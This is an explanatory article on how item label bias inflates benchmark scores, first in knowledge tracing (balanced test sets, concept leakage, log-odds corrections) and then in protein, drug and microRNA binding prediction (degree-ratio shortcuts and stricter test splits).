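As with any item-only baseline, these figures don't reveal how much of a deep model's score came from the question.

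### Scores on balanced tests

To build the balanced test set, Cui and colleagues sampled from the test answers to each question until correct and incorrect answers were equally common. They kept the number of answers per question the same, so some answers appear several times and others not at all. If a question had 90 correct and 10 incorrect answers, the new set would hold 50 draws from each group, and each incorrect answer would appear about five times. They changed only the answers used for scoring and did not retrain the models, which still read each student's complete history.

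Average AUC fell by 9.5 points on ASSIST09, 9.0 on ASSIST17 and 15.8 on EdNet, and average accuracy fell by 11.2, 10.2 and 17.3 percentage points, respectively. The next table gives the balanced scores of all six models that Cui and colleagues tested without correcting for bias. *Bayesian knowledge tracing* (BKT) is an older method that treats each concept as either mastered or not, and estimates the chance of mastery from the student's answers. SAKT and SAINT are attention-based.

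| Model | ASSIST09: AUC (accuracy) | ASSIST17: AUC (accuracy) | EdNet: AUC (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BKT | 0.503 (50.1%) | 0.543 (52.4%) | 0.529 (51.3%) |
| SAKT | 0.649 (59.9%) | 0.581 (56.3%) | 0.552 (52.8%) |
| SAINT | 0.687 (62.2%) | 0.589 (55.4%) | 0.548 (52.4%) |
| DKT | 0.629 (58.4%) | 0.664 (61.0%) | 0.528 (51.4%) |
| DKVMN | 0.667 (61.1%) | 0.671 (61.2%) | 0.561 (52.6%) |
| AKT | 0.686 (62.1%) | 0.659 (59.6%) | 0.567 (52.5%) |

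Cui and colleagues conclude that the models' success "largely stems from memorizing" the answer bias. The drops in score alone can't establish this, since sound models also lose accuracy on such tests. On a perfectly balanced set, the question baseline would drop to an AUC of 0.5, a fall of 18 points on each ASSISTments dataset and 20 on EdNet. The deep models lost about half as much on the ASSISTments data and stayed well above chance, so they were using something besides the question's average. On EdNet they lost nearly four fifths as much as the baseline would and ended up close to chance.

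A model can score near chance on a balanced test because it extracts little from the students' histories, whether or not it has memorised anything about the questions. BKT works only with concepts, so it can't have memorised individual questions, yet it did worst on ASSIST09 and ASSIST17 and close to worst on EdNet.

### Too few answers to balance

The balancing is hardest to interpret on ASSIST09. With about 16 answers per question and a fifth of the students in the test set, the average question has only about three test answers, compared with about ten on EdNet and about 60 on ASSIST17. These averages also don't show how many questions have fewer answers. When Yan and colleagues split the same dataset by time, the median question had about three answers in the portion they used for their corrections.

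With so few answers, many questions have only correct or only incorrect ones. If students get a question right 80% of the time, three test answers will be all correct or all incorrect 52% of the time (0.8³ + 0.2³). Resampling can't balance a question when all its answers are the same. The described procedure also requires each question to have equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers while keeping its original count, which is impossible for a question with a single test answer.

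Cui and colleagues do not explain what they did with these one-sided questions, either in the paper or in the readme for their code, *The implementation of the paper Do We Fully Understand Students’ Knowledge States?*. If they left them in, models can still benefit from using question averages on the balanced set, and the effect of balancing is larger than the reported 9.5 points. If they dropped them, the test has a higher share of frequently answered and evenly split questions, and part of the fall in score could come from this. The problem is largely absent from ASSIST17, where the fall was about the same size, so the overall finding does not depend on ASSIST09.

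### An older dispute over deep and simple models

Researchers were arguing about what deep models add before Cui and colleagues measured answer bias. DKT was introduced in 2015 and reported to be a large improvement over BKT. A year later, Khajah, Lindsey and Mozer's *How Deep Is Knowledge Tracing?* extended BKT to allow for forgetting, differences in student ability, and skills inferred from the data. The extended version did about as well as DKT.

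In *Back to the Basics* (2016), Wilson and colleagues found that models based on item response theory, a method from educational testing, matched or beat DKT. In the simplest such model, the probability of a correct answer is σ(θ − d), where θ is the student's ability and d is the question's difficulty. Gervet and colleagues found more mixed results in *When Is Deep Learning the Best Approach to Knowledge Tracing?* (2020). Logistic regression with well-chosen features did best on moderate-sized datasets, and DKT did best on very large ones or where the exact order of events mattered most.

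The dispute was partly about inputs. A model with a difficulty parameter for each question has information that the original DKT discards, so a simple model can beat DKT because it received the question's identity. A new deep model that adds question identities may beat DKT for the same reason. Liu and colleagues compared ten models under one procedure and found that most of the later deep models did not beat DKT, but AKT did. AKT led the next-best model by 1.5 to 3.1 points of AUC on the four datasets that label both questions and concepts, but by only 0.3 and 1.1 points on two others that lack one of these labels. Liu and colleagues credit the difficulty parameter with much of AKT's advantage, although AKT's attention mechanism also differs from the other models'.

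None of this was easy to settle from published scores. Liu and colleagues found that reported AUCs for DKT on ASSISTments2009, the source of ASSIST09, ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. They trace part of that spread to an evaluation mistake unrelated to item label bias.

### When one concept gives away the next

The mistake arises when a model works with concepts and a question has more than one. Suppose a student correctly answers 1 + 5 − 3, which the platform tags with addition and subtraction. Many programs expand this answer into two steps, (addition, correct) and (subtraction, correct). If the program then tests the steps one at a time, the model receives the result for addition before it predicts the result for subtraction, and the two are always the same because they record the same answer. In real use, a platform has neither result when it needs the prediction.

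This is leakage, unlike the use of question averages. Liu and colleagues measured it by testing each model twice, once predicting a question's concepts step by step and once predicting them independently. The step-by-step method raised AUC by an average of 8.4 points on ASSISTments2009, which has 1.20 concepts per question, and 13.1 points on Algebra2005, which has 1.36. On two datasets with barely more than one concept per question, it added less than a point.

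For DKT on ASSISTments2009, the leak raised AUC from 0.742 to 0.826. This increase is larger than the gap between DKT and any other model in the comparison when all are tested properly. A researcher who tested a new model with the leak and an older one without it could therefore report a big improvement where none existed. The leak also inflates some models' scores more than others, adding 10.7 points for DKT and 23.9 for SAINT on Algebra2005.

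Testing properly doesn't undo the effect on training. Badran and Preisach point out that a model trained on expanded steps can learn to recognise when two steps belong to the same question and copy the earlier result. Neighbouring results are at least as likely to agree as to belong to the same question, so copying helps in training, but it is useless in a proper test.

Badran and Preisach replaced every concept in ASSISTments2009 with two copies of itself. This added no information about students or questions, but it gave every question at least two concepts that always occurred together. In a proper test, AUC fell from 0.699 to 0.631 for DKT and from 0.733 to 0.636 for AKT. They also trained versions in which a neutral "mask" label replaced the result at every step except the last for each question. These versions scored about the same on the original and duplicated datasets, with an AUC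 of 0.72 for DKT and 0.75 for AKT.

Masking helped most on data with many concepts per question. On Riiid2020, which comes from the same tutoring service as EdNet and has 2.3 concepts per question, masking raised DKT from 0.596 to 0.657 and AKT from 0.614 to 0.741. Some of the improvement may come from better model selection, because the researchers chose among the unmasked models during training by their step-by-step scores, which the leak distorts.

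So the leak inflates scores under careless testing but lowers them under careful testing. *Enhancing Knowledge Tracing through Leakage-Free and Recency-Aware Embeddings* (2025) uses the careful method for models prone to the leak, and adds that fair comparisons must measure the length of a student's history in questions rather than concepts.

### With and without the question's identity

The leak-free results from Badran and Preisach make it easier to judge what question identity contributes. Their masked DKT takes only concepts as input, their DKVMN only questions, and their masked AKT both.

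| Dataset | Answers per question, roughly | Concepts only (masked DKT) | Questions only (DKVMN) | Both (masked AKT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riiid2020 | 74 | 0.657 | 0.733 | 0.741 |
| ASSISTments2009 | 16 | 0.719 | 0.722 | 0.754 |
| Algebra2005 | 4 | 0.818 | 0.777 | 0.828 |

On Riiid2020, the model that takes questions as input beats the one that takes concepts by 7.6 points. Cui and colleagues' baseline, which uses no student history, reached 0.702 on a different sample from the same service, also higher than the masked DKT. On Algebra2005 the order reverses, presumably because four answers are too few to learn much about a question. The models differ in architecture as well as input, so the table doesn't show exactly how many points come from question identity. But the results are consistent with the other evidence that the question matters most on the EdNet data.

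Yan and colleagues estimated their per-question correction for trained models from answers collected after training, pulling the estimates for rarely answered questions towards zero, and tested it on even later answers. Averaged over five models, the correction raised AUC by 3.7 points on ASSIST17, 3.9 on data from the maths platform Eedi, and 2.8 on ASSIST09. It contains no information about individual students, so the models had missed a good deal of the information that the question alone can provide.

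The correction also narrowed the differences between models. AKT's lead over DKVMN fell from 5.1 points to 0.6 on Eedi and from 3.5 to 1.1 on ASSIST17. In these two comparisons, most of AKT's advantage came from better estimates of how hard each question is. The corrections may also reflect changes in difficulty since training, which would not appear in a test on randomly chosen students from the same period.

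### Newer models, including language models

Later papers rarely report a question-only score alongside their models' scores, so the result from Cui and colleagues is hard to replicate from published tables. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) define a smoothed question average in *An Information-Theoretic Evaluation Framework for Benchmark and Model Diagnosis in Knowledge Tracing*, but they use it mainly as part of a reference predictor that also tracks the student's ability.

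In *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate*, Bhattacharyya, Mitton and colleagues (2026) trained models on data from 12,800 students on an online learning platform and tested them on 1,600 others who answered the same questions. A baseline that they describe as predicting each question's average rate of correct answers was right 66.5% of the time. DKT reached 71.8% and SAKT 72.7%, so students' answer history appears to add five or six percentage points, about the same as on ASSIST09.

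However, 66.5% is also the overall share of correct answers in their test data. A real table of question averages would match that figure if most answers to almost every question were correct, which is unlikely with more than 4,000 questions of varying difficulty. The baseline may have predicted "correct" every time. In that case, the score of a real table is unknown, and the history's contribution could be smaller.

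The same study tested general-purpose language models by prompting them with a student's past answers and asking whether the next answer would be correct. GPT-4o-mini was right 58.6% of the time, Qwen2.5-7B 64.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 66.5%. These are small models, well behind the best available in late 2026. They had not been trained on data from the platform, so they could estimate a question's difficulty only from its text and the history in the prompt. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), which introduces a dataset of 1.7 million student responses, also reports that language models barely reached a trivial baseline and predicted correct answers too often.

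Bhattacharyya and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-1B, a small open model, on the platform's data, which raised its score from 33.5% to 71.0%. The first score was low largely because the model often failed to answer in the required format. Their best result, 72.8%, came from a small transformer that receives a vector computed by a language model from the text of each question, its concept, and common misconceptions about it. SAKT did almost as well with only question numbers. Since the training and test students answered the same questions, the text vector can identify a question just as a number does, and a model can learn the question's average from either.

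## Does a lower score on a balanced test set prove that a model used the shortcut?

A lower score on a balanced test set doesn't prove that a model used the shortcut. A model that predicted each student's exact probability of answering each question correctly would also score lower on such a test set, and its score can fall nearly as much as that of a table of question averages. Cui and colleagues measured falls of 9 to 16 points of AUC and took them as evidence that deep models had memorised how students usually do on each question. But a question's difficulty also helps predict the next answer, so a good model should use it.

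### Difficulty as bias and as information

It is reasonable to interpret a lower score as a sign of memorisation, because question averages alone score only at chance on a perfectly balanced test. Cui and colleagues also worry that high scores earned from averages look like progress towards understanding what students know. In one of their examples, a student who had repeatedly made mistakes on a concept then got an easy question about it. DKT predicted a correct answer, but the student got it wrong.

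That example is weaker evidence of a shortcut than it seems. If even weak students usually get the question right, "correct" was the best prediction available, even though it will sometimes be wrong.

Cui and colleagues formalize their case with a causal diagram in which the question affects the answer by two routes. One runs through the student's knowledge of what the question requires, and the other, which they identify with answer bias, goes directly from question to answer. In their diagram, difficulty is therefore a cause of the answer. A hard question remains hard for new students, whereas the position rule in the stars-and-moons example fails as soon as the positions change.

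Educational testing has long used the same statistic to measure difficulty. Classical test theory defines difficulty as the share of incorrect answers, 1 − (number correct / number of answers). *Interpretable Difficulty-Aware Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues* uses this share as the true difficulty of a concept to check the difficulties its model learned. A question that 90% of students get right has a difficulty of 0.1 by this definition and a strong answer bias by Cui and colleagues' definition.

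Item response theory goes further and separates a question's difficulty from the ability of the students who answered it. In its one-parameter form, also called the Rasch model, the log-odds of a correct answer, ln(P / (1 − P)), equal θ − d, where θ is the student's ability and d is the question's difficulty. The difficulty cancels when we compare two students on the same question, but we still need it to predict either student's answer.

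The separation matters because a question's average also depends on who answered it. If a platform gives a question only to its best students, the average makes the question look easier than it is. A model that memorises the average then learns a mixture of the question's difficulty and the effect of how the platform assigns questions, and that effect may change when the platform assigns them differently.

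Knowing how difficult questions are helps a model predict answers much better. *DrawOffer* (2026) tests the knowledge-tracing component of its career-support system on three education datasets. On EdNet, the component's AUC was 0.652 without trained difficulties, 0.677 with one difficulty per skill, and 0.758 with one per question. A plain item-response model scored 0.763, well ahead of DKT at 0.703. On Junyi, DKT scored highest at 0.796, and the item-response model scored 0.777. The scores are compatible with treating the component's gain of 0.106 on EdNet as inflation, if difficulty is regarded as a shortcut, or as an improvement, if the goal is to predict answers.

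### A perfect model on a balanced test

A small example shows how misleading a balanced test can be. Suppose 100 strong and 100 weak students each answer one easy and one hard question. The last column of the table gives the expected counts after balancing each question to 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers.

| Question | Students | Chance of a correct answer | Correct / incorrect | Correct / incorrect after balancing |
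|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Strong | 0.95 | 95 / 5 | 52.8 / 25 |
| Easy | Weak | 0.85 | 85 / 15 | 47.2 / 75 |
| Hard | Strong | 0.30 | 30 / 70 | 75 / 43.75 |
| Hard | Weak | 0.10 | 10 / 90 | 25 / 56.25 |

The *complete model* is one that uses all four probabilities. No model that distinguishes students only as strong or weak could be more accurate on the original answers. The complete model predicts "correct" for everyone on the easy question, since even weak students have an 85% chance, and "incorrect" for everyone on the hard one. It gets 180 + 160 = 340 of 400 predictions right, or 85%. The table of question averages, 0.9 and 0.2, makes the same predictions and also scores 85%, so the complete model's information about students does not raise its accuracy.

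The complete model has a slightly higher AUC than the table. The 220 correct and 180 incorrect answers form 39,600 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. In 29,600 pairs, the answers belong to different questions, and both predictors get 28,800 of these right by ranking the easy question above the hard one. In the other 10,000, both answers belong to the same question. The table ties on all of these, and a tie counts as half, so it scores 5,000. The complete model scores 6,500, including half credit for its ties. The AUCs are therefore 33,800 / 39,600 = 0.854 for the table and 35,300 / 39,600 = 0.891 for the complete model.

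On the balanced test, both predictors are right exactly half the time. The table's AUC falls 35 points to 0.5, and the complete model's falls 32 points to 0.574. A researcher who saw only these drops could hardly tell the memorising table from the best possible model.

The complete model scores poorly on the balanced test because it still ranks every answer to the easy question above every answer to the hard one. Half the pairs in that test compare different questions, and its ranking of those is right as often as wrong, which gives an AUC of 0.5. Its AUC on pairs that share a question is still 0.648, so its overall AUC is the average of the two, 0.574. In a real dataset with thousands of questions, nearly all pairs compare different questions, so what a model has learned about students can change the ranking mainly where two questions are about equally difficult.

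A worse model can even score higher on the balanced test. Suppose a predictor has no access to the question and uses only whether the student is strong or weak, where strong students get 62.5% of answers right and weak ones 47.5%. On the original answers, it has 57.5% accuracy and an AUC of 0.576, far below the complete model. On the balanced test, it reaches 64.8% and 0.648, well above the complete model, even though the complete model has all the same information and more.

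That predictor's score rises on the balanced test, so a fall is somewhat informative. When a platform assigns questions without regard to ability, a large fall suggests that a model uses something about the questions. It doesn't show whether the model also uses the students' histories, which the definition of a shortcut depends on.

### Correcting predictions for a balanced test

The complete model could do much better on the balanced test just by allowing for the changed frequencies, without learning anything new about students.

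Suppose a question's average is p and the model gives a student a probability P of answering it correctly. To make half the answers correct, balancing multiplies the number of correct answers by 0.5/p and the number of incorrect ones by 0.5/(1 − p). The odds of a correct answer therefore change by a factor of (1 − p)/p. In logarithms,

corrected log-odds = ln(P / (1 − P)) − ln(p / (1 − p))

so the correction subtracts the question's own log-odds from the prediction. For a strong student on the easy question, the odds are 19 to 1, and the question's odds are 9 to 1. Dividing gives 2.11, a probability of 0.679. The balanced counts agree, since 52.8 of the 77.8 answers from strong students are correct. The same calculation gives 0.386 for weak students on the easy question, and 0.632 and 0.308 for strong and weak students on the hard one.

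The corrected model predicts "correct" for strong students and "incorrect" for weak ones on both questions. Its accuracy rises from 50% to 64.8% and its AUC from 0.574 to 0.663. The same correction applied to the table of averages gives a probability of 0.5 for every answer, and the AUC stays at 0.5.

| Predictor | Original test: accuracy, AUC | Balanced test: accuracy, AUC | Within-question AUC, both tests |
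|---|---|---|---|
| Question averages | 85%, 0.854 | 50%, 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Student type only | 57.5%, 0.576 | 64.8%, 0.648 | 0.648 |
| Complete model | 85%, 0.891 | 50%, 0.574 | 0.648 |
| Complete model, corrected | 57.5%, 0.753 | 64.8%, 0.663 | 0.648 |

*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) sets out the general form of this correction, which statisticians have known for decades. Its motivating example is a medical study that recruits equal numbers of sick and healthy people. A classifier trained on such data will overestimate the risk of disease in a population where the disease is rare. The correction multiplies each label's predicted probability by the ratio of its new frequency to its old one, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Most important for balanced tests, the paper points out that even an optimal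 model stops being optimal once the label frequencies change.

Saerens and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy on artificial data. They trained a small neural network on equal numbers of two classes and tested it on sets with different proportions. When the first class made up 10% of the test set, the network was right 90.1% of the time, and 94.0% after a correction using the true class frequencies. When the first class made up 90%, the figures were 88.5% and 92.0%. When the classes were equal, as in training, the correction changed nothing.

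Their formula requires the mix of examples within each label to stay the same while the number of examples with each label changes. Randomly resampling a question's answers meets this condition on average. For example, the students who got the easy question right are still 53% strong and 47% weak after balancing. A test that also changed the mix of students within each label would need a different correction.

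Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, apply the idea to datasets in which some labels are much rarer than others. They subtract the logarithm of each label's frequency from the model's score for that label, and show that this is the best rule for minimising *balanced error*, the average of the labels' error rates. They use one set of frequencies for the whole dataset, but with two labels and separate frequencies for each question, their rule becomes the subtraction above.

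The correction can also happen during training. Menon and colleagues add the log-frequencies to the model's scores inside the loss function, then leave them out when the model makes predictions. A knowledge-tracing model trained this way would have a fixed term for each question's log-odds, and the rest of the network would learn what remains. It could beat an ordinary model by a wide margin on a balanced test, and its designers might mistake the gain for better modeling of students. CORE, Cui and colleagues' debiasing method, subtracts a learned question effect from its predictions, so its gains on balanced tests need to be checked for the same problem.

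A fair check is to correct the older model as well. In the example, the complete model and its corrected version differ by 15 points in accuracy and 9 in AUC, and a new method would have to improve on the older model by more than that. The check also helps to interpret a drop on the balanced test set. If the model's score recovers after the correction, the model had learned more about students than its uncorrected score suggested. Cui and colleagues don't report corrected scores for DKT, DKVMN or AKT, so their balanced results can't show how much those models had learned.

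Two practical problems limit the check. Neural networks often give probabilities that are too extreme or too cautious, so Menon and colleagues advise rescaling them before the subtraction or choosing the size of the subtraction on held-out data. The question averages also need smoothing, because a question with only correct answers would otherwise have infinite log-odds.

Yan and colleagues ran into the second problem with their per-question correction, which adds an offset to the log-odds. A version that estimated a separate offset for every question and period without smoothing lowered AUC on ASSIST09 by 1.3 points. They also restate a proof that applying the same strictly increasing function to every prediction can't change AUC, because it preserves their order. Offsets that differ between questions do change the order, so they can raise AUC on an ordinary test by adding question difficulty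 to the predictions and on a balanced test by removing it.

### What stays the same

Within-question AUC is 0.639 for the easy question and 0.656 for the hard one, both before and after balancing. For the easy question, the original data contain 180 × 20 = 3,600 pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. A pair counts as 1 if the correct answer ranks higher and 0.5 if the two tie. Each of the 95 correct answers from strong students ranks above the 15 incorrect ones from weak students and ties with the 5 from strong students, which contributes 95 × (15 + 2.5) = 1,662.5. Each of the 85 correct answers from weak students ties with the 15 and ranks below the 5, which contributes 85 × 7.5 = 637.5. The total is 2,300 out of 3,600, or 0.639.

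Balancing changes the number of correct and incorrect answers, but not which students gave them. If the number of incorrect answers grows fivefold and the proportions of strong and weak students stay the same, both the number of pairs and the number ranked correctly grow fivefold, so the score doesn't change. In an actual random resample, the score will vary slightly by chance. The log-odds correction also has no effect, because it adds the same constant to all of a question's scores. Removing difficulty before a balanced test therefore doesn't improve a model's score on this measure.

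Whether the score stays the same after balancing depends on how researchers combine the questions. A simple average gives 0.648 on both the original and the balanced data. Weighting each question by its number of pairs gives 0.650 on the original data and 0.648 on the balanced data, because balancing changes the weights.

An early dispute in knowledge tracing was partly about this choice. Khajah, Lindsey and Mozer (2016), in *How Deep is Knowledge Tracing?*, suspected that the paper introducing DKT had computed AUC differently for its two models. Its code for DKT pooled all the predictions, but its figure for BKT looked like an average of separate AUCs for each skill. It reported AUCs of 0.67 for BKT and 0.86 for DKT on an ASSISTments dataset. With pooled predictions, BKT reached 0.73, which removed almost a third of the gap. Averaging by skill gives a model no credit for predicting which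 skills are easier, and it gives a skill with a handful of answers as much weight as one with thousands. Either method can be reasonable, but a comparison has to use the same one for both models.

Pooled AUC can also mislead in the opposite way. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) evaluates estimates of task difficulty by how well they help predict who will solve each task. With difficulties fitted by an item-response model, AUC was 0.937. With the same difficulty for every task, it was still 0.715, because the solvers' abilities alone produced a good part of the ranking. Giving each task the average difficulty of its benchmark raised AUC to 0.806, though these estimates can't be used to tell which of two tasks in the same benchmark is harder. The paper therefore compares tasks within each benchmark, much as within-question AUC compares students within each question.

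The weakness of within-question AUC is that it needs many test answers per question. If a question has two correct answers and one incorrect, its AUC can only be 0, 0.5 or 1 when there are no ties. For a model that guesses at random, the AUC has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.19 with five answers of each kind, and the standard deviation is still about 0.08 with thirty of each. Averaging over thousands of questions removes most of this noise, but questions with only correct or only incorrect answers have no AUC at all, so the measure suits ASSIST17 much better than ASSIST09.

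### When difficulty should count

Whether a model should use question difficulty depends on its task, and predicting a student's next answer requires it. A platform that wants to set exercises a student has a reasonable chance of solving needs to know that a weak student will probably get the easy question right and the hard one wrong. The corrected model puts that student's chance on the easy question at 0.386, but the true chance is 0.85. On the original test, the correction lowers the complete model's accuracy from 85% to 57.5% and its AUC from 0.891 to 0.753. Critics of VQA-CP, a benchmark of image questions in which answer frequencies differ between training and testing, make a similar complaint about models tuned to that difference.

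An estimate of what a student knows should not include the question's difficulty. The complete model gives a weak student 0.85 on the easy question and a strong student 0.30 on the hard one. A teacher who read those numbers as levels of knowledge would rank the weak student above the strong one. In the item-response formula, the teacher needs θ rather than θ − d.

A model should still use difficulty to calculate its estimate. If strong and weak students are equally common, a correct answer to the easy question raises the probability that a student is strong from 50% to only 53%, because nearly everyone gets it right. A correct answer to the hard question raises it to 75%. A model that ignored which question the student had answered would estimate 57% in both cases. So a knowledge-tracing model needs to account for how hard the past questions were, even when its users don't want the difficulty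 of the next question to affect its estimate.

Jiang and colleagues measure what a student's history adds without removing question difficulty, treating the question's identity as a legitimate input. For each question, they take the entropy of its average and subtract the average entropy of predictions that also use the student's past answers. They caution that the difference is only a diagnostic, since a poor predictor can distort it. In the two-question example, where the true probabilities are known, the difference is 0.02 bits for the easy question and 0.05 for the hard one. Knowing which question a student faces provides 0.40 bits, more than ten times the average of those two gains.

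## How much did it inflate results on protein, drug and microRNA binding?

On several popular benchmarks for molecular binding, a predictor that uses only how often each molecule binds in the training data scores about as well as deep networks given the molecules' full sequences. When both test molecules are absent from the training data, most of those networks score close to chance. Item label bias also inflated scores for microRNAs, but by less, and models trained on corrected data now predict microRNA binding better than earlier models did.

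### How a model turns two sequences into one answer

The models take proteins, drugs and microRNAs as input in the form of strings of characters. MicroRNAs are pieces of RNA about 22 letters long. They guide a protein called Argonaute to partly matching sites on longer RNA molecules, which reduces how much protein the cell makes from those molecules.

A typical model encodes each molecule's string separately as a vector. Another network combines the two vectors and outputs the probability that the molecules bind. This network is meant to learn how well the molecules fit together, such as whether a pocket in the protein suits the shape of the drug. But the same string always produces the same vector, so the vector also identifies the molecule. The network can therefore learn each molecule's general tendency to bind, much as a knowledge-tracing model can learn each question's difficulty.

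The degree ratio is the counterpart of a question's average. It is the share of a molecule's pairs in the training data that bind. (In network science, a node's degree is its number of links.) In *AI-Bind* (2021), an earlier version of their study of shuffled features, Chatterjee, Walters and colleagues examined the training data of DeepPurpose, a family of deep models for predicting drug binding. They found that 92% of the 10,416 small molecules and 52% of the 1,391 proteins had only binding or only non-binding pairs. Some of this imbalance is unavoidable, because a molecule with a single recorded pair must have a ratio of 0 or 1.

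The labels come from BindingDB, a public database of binding strengths measured by the dissociation constant K_d, which is lower when two molecules bind more tightly. Pairs with a K_d below 30 nanomolar count as binding, and about 16% of the records meet this cut-off. Molecules with more records tend to bind more tightly. The rank correlation between the number of records and the average K_d is −0.47 for proteins and −0.29 for small molecules.

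Differences in the number of records per molecule would not create a shortcut by themselves. If binding strength were unrelated to the number of records, every record would have the same 16% chance of being positive, so degree ratios would differ only by chance and would not help to predict new pairs. Chatterjee and colleagues confirmed this in simulated networks. A degree-only model predicted labels well when the simulation copied the correlations in the real data, but not after they shuffled the binding strengths.

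Generated negatives can create the bias in protein interaction datasets. Suppose researchers give each protein about five random partners as negatives. A *hub*, a protein with many known partners, might have 100 binding pairs, so about 95% of its pairs (100/105) would be binding. For a protein with one known partner, the share would be about 17% (1/6). A model could then do well by predicting that hubs bind and other proteins don't. In one dataset that Nogueira-Rodríguez and colleagues describe, 94.4% of the proteins appear only in binding pairs or only in non-binding pairs.

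### Protein pairs

Papers on predicting protein interactions from sequence typically report accuracies of 95% to 99%. Bernett and colleagues doubted these figures because proteins bind through their three-dimensional shapes, and predicting the structure of protein complexes was still an open problem. They reviewed 32 methods, found code for 12, and tested six that use deep learning on seven datasets, two from yeast and five from humans.

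The bias was strongest in HUANG and PAN, two human datasets in which the negative pairs cover the proteins evenly while the positive pairs concentrate on hubs. Bernett and colleagues estimated how accurate a program could be using only degree ratios. In HUANG, 87% of the positive test pairs include a protein whose training pairs were mostly positive, and 86% of the negative test pairs include one whose training pairs were mostly negative. A program that got all of these right and guessed on the rest would have an accuracy of 86.5% plus half of the remaining 13.5%, or 93.25%.

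| Dataset | Positive test pairs with a mostly positive protein | Negative test pairs with a mostly negative protein | Estimated accuracy from degree | Median published accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HUANG | 87% | 86% | 93.25% | 98.43% |
| PAN | 92% | 90% | 95.5% | 96.82% |
| RICHOUX-STRICT | 40% | 51% | 72.75% | 77.29% |

RICHOUX-STRICT is a human dataset built with no hub proteins in the test set. All the methods did much worse on it, and most scored close to the estimate.

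The estimate is rough. It counts every such pair as correct, even one that joins a hub to a protein that rarely binds, and it ignores weaker tendencies, such as a ratio of 0.7, that would also improve a guess. But it is directly supported by two simple algorithms that used only the network of training pairs, without sequences. They scored close to the estimates for HUANG and PAN, as did most of the other methods.

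Rewiring the positive training pairs generally lowered scores only slightly. The best deep result was still 97%, and the best result from a simple baseline was 89%.

When Bernett and colleagues trained the models on one of their two dissimilar groups of proteins and tested them on the other, every method scored at or near chance. The training sets were about half their usual size, but this doesn't explain the drop. When the models were trained on a similar number of pairs that each joined a protein from one group to a protein from the other, scores were generally excellent again, because many of the test proteins also appeared in the training data.

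Two of the six deep methods, D-SCRIPT and Topsy-Turvy, scored poorly even on most of the ordinary random splits because they overfitted. Both improved when training stopped earlier.

### Sequence similarity has a separate role

A model can also score well on a random split by using sequence similarity. If protein A resembles A′, protein B resembles B′, and the training data list A′ and B′ as partners, the model can reasonably predict that A and B interact. This prediction depends on both proteins together, so it is not an item shortcut, and it has a biological basis, since similar sequences may contain the same binding site. But sequence similarity does not help with proteins that resemble nothing in the training data.

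SPRINT, which only compares sequences, did about as well as the deep models on the larger datasets, so sequence similarity alone can produce a high score. The comparison is inexact because SPRINT's score is the area under the precision–recall curve, while the other models' scores are accuracy.

After rewiring, similarity helped less than direct information about degree. On HUANG and PAN, the baselines that used similarity lost more accuracy than the two algorithms that used only the network. Training and testing on dissimilar groups removes the help from both similarity and degree information, so we can't tell from the near-chance scores how much each contributed.

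The negative examples may contain another clue to the label. In four of the seven datasets, they are mainly pairs of proteins that are unlikely to meet because they are found in different parts of the cell. Bernett and colleagues cite work by Ben-Hur and Noble showing that this choice makes the task look considerably easier than it is. A model that recognised where each protein is usually found could score well without predicting binding. This may help explain the results on GUO, a yeast dataset where the median published accuracy is 94.75% even though only 14% of proteins have a single kind of label.

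Degree also matters in the yeast data. Nogueira-Rodríguez and colleagues trained simple classifiers on protein vectors from large language models. On a random split, the classifiers' per-protein Matthews coefficient was only about as high as their standard coefficient on unseen proteins, where the per-protein score was even lower. In earlier work by the same researchers, an item-only baseline was competitive with more complex models.

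### A protein test set without the degree clue

Bernett and colleagues built a human dataset, which they call a gold standard, to test future models more fairly. They divided all human proteins into three dissimilar groups, for training, validation and testing, and kept only the recorded interactions within each group. They generated negatives by listing each protein once for every interaction it had, then drawing random pairs from the list. A hub with 100 partners is listed 100 times, so it appears in about 100 negative pairs and has a degree ratio near one half. They also filtered out proteins whose sequences were too similar to others in the data, using a 40% threshold. The final dataset has 274,500 pairs.

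The six deep methods were 50% to 56% accurate on this test, and newer models do better. The figures in the next table come from *Dual Cross-Attention Network for Hierarchical Feature Fusion in Protein-Protein Interaction Prediction*, which introduces the DCAPPI model.

| Model | Yeast data, random split: accuracy | Gold standard: accuracy | Gold standard: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIPR (one of the original six) | 97.1% | 52.2% | 0.53 |
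| DCAPPI | 98.6% | 64.3% | 0.70 |
| C3PI | not reported | 64.6% | 0.70 |
| TUnA | not reported | 65.0% | 0.70 |

The older yeast benchmark greatly exaggerated how well PIPR and DCAPPI predict interactions, but it showed a smaller gap between them. The two models are 1.5 percentage points apart on the yeast data and 12 points apart on the stricter gold standard.

Most models encode the two proteins separately. Liu, Young and colleagues (2025), in *PLM-interact*, instead gave both sequences to a single transformer, so that its attention layers could connect amino acids in one protein with those in the other. They trained it to fill in hidden amino acids and to predict whether the two proteins interact. On the gold standard it reached an AUC of 0.70, the same as TUnA, although they used only 80% of the training data because of computing limits.

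PLM-interact, TUnA and DCAPPI all build on ESM-2, a language model trained on tens of millions of protein sequences, which may explain why such different designs reach the same score. They can't have done so by memorising each protein's degree, since the test proteins are new and hubs have about as many negative pairs as positive ones.

Similarity between the training and test data may still contribute to the score of 0.70. *Addendum* (Joeres, Blumenthal and Kalinina, 2026) measures how much similarity remains between the training, validation and test parts of several published datasets. The gold standard scored 0.364, where lower is better, and a new split of the same data by the authors' own program, DataSAIL, scored 0.047. Many weak resemblances can add up to a large total even when no two sequences are close. The paper reports no model scores for the new split, so it is unclear how far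 0.70 would fall.

Other results for PLM-interact suggest that the choice of test matters as much as the choice of model. After training on human proteins, it reached an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.71 on a yeast benchmark where one pair in eleven interacts. Chance on this measure equals the share of positive pairs, which is 0.09 in that benchmark. On the gold standard, where chance is 0.5, it scored only 0.69. Even when tested on another species, both PLM-interact and TUnA did better on proteins that were more similar to the human ones. The negatives in the yeast benchmark are also random pairs, not matched for degree.

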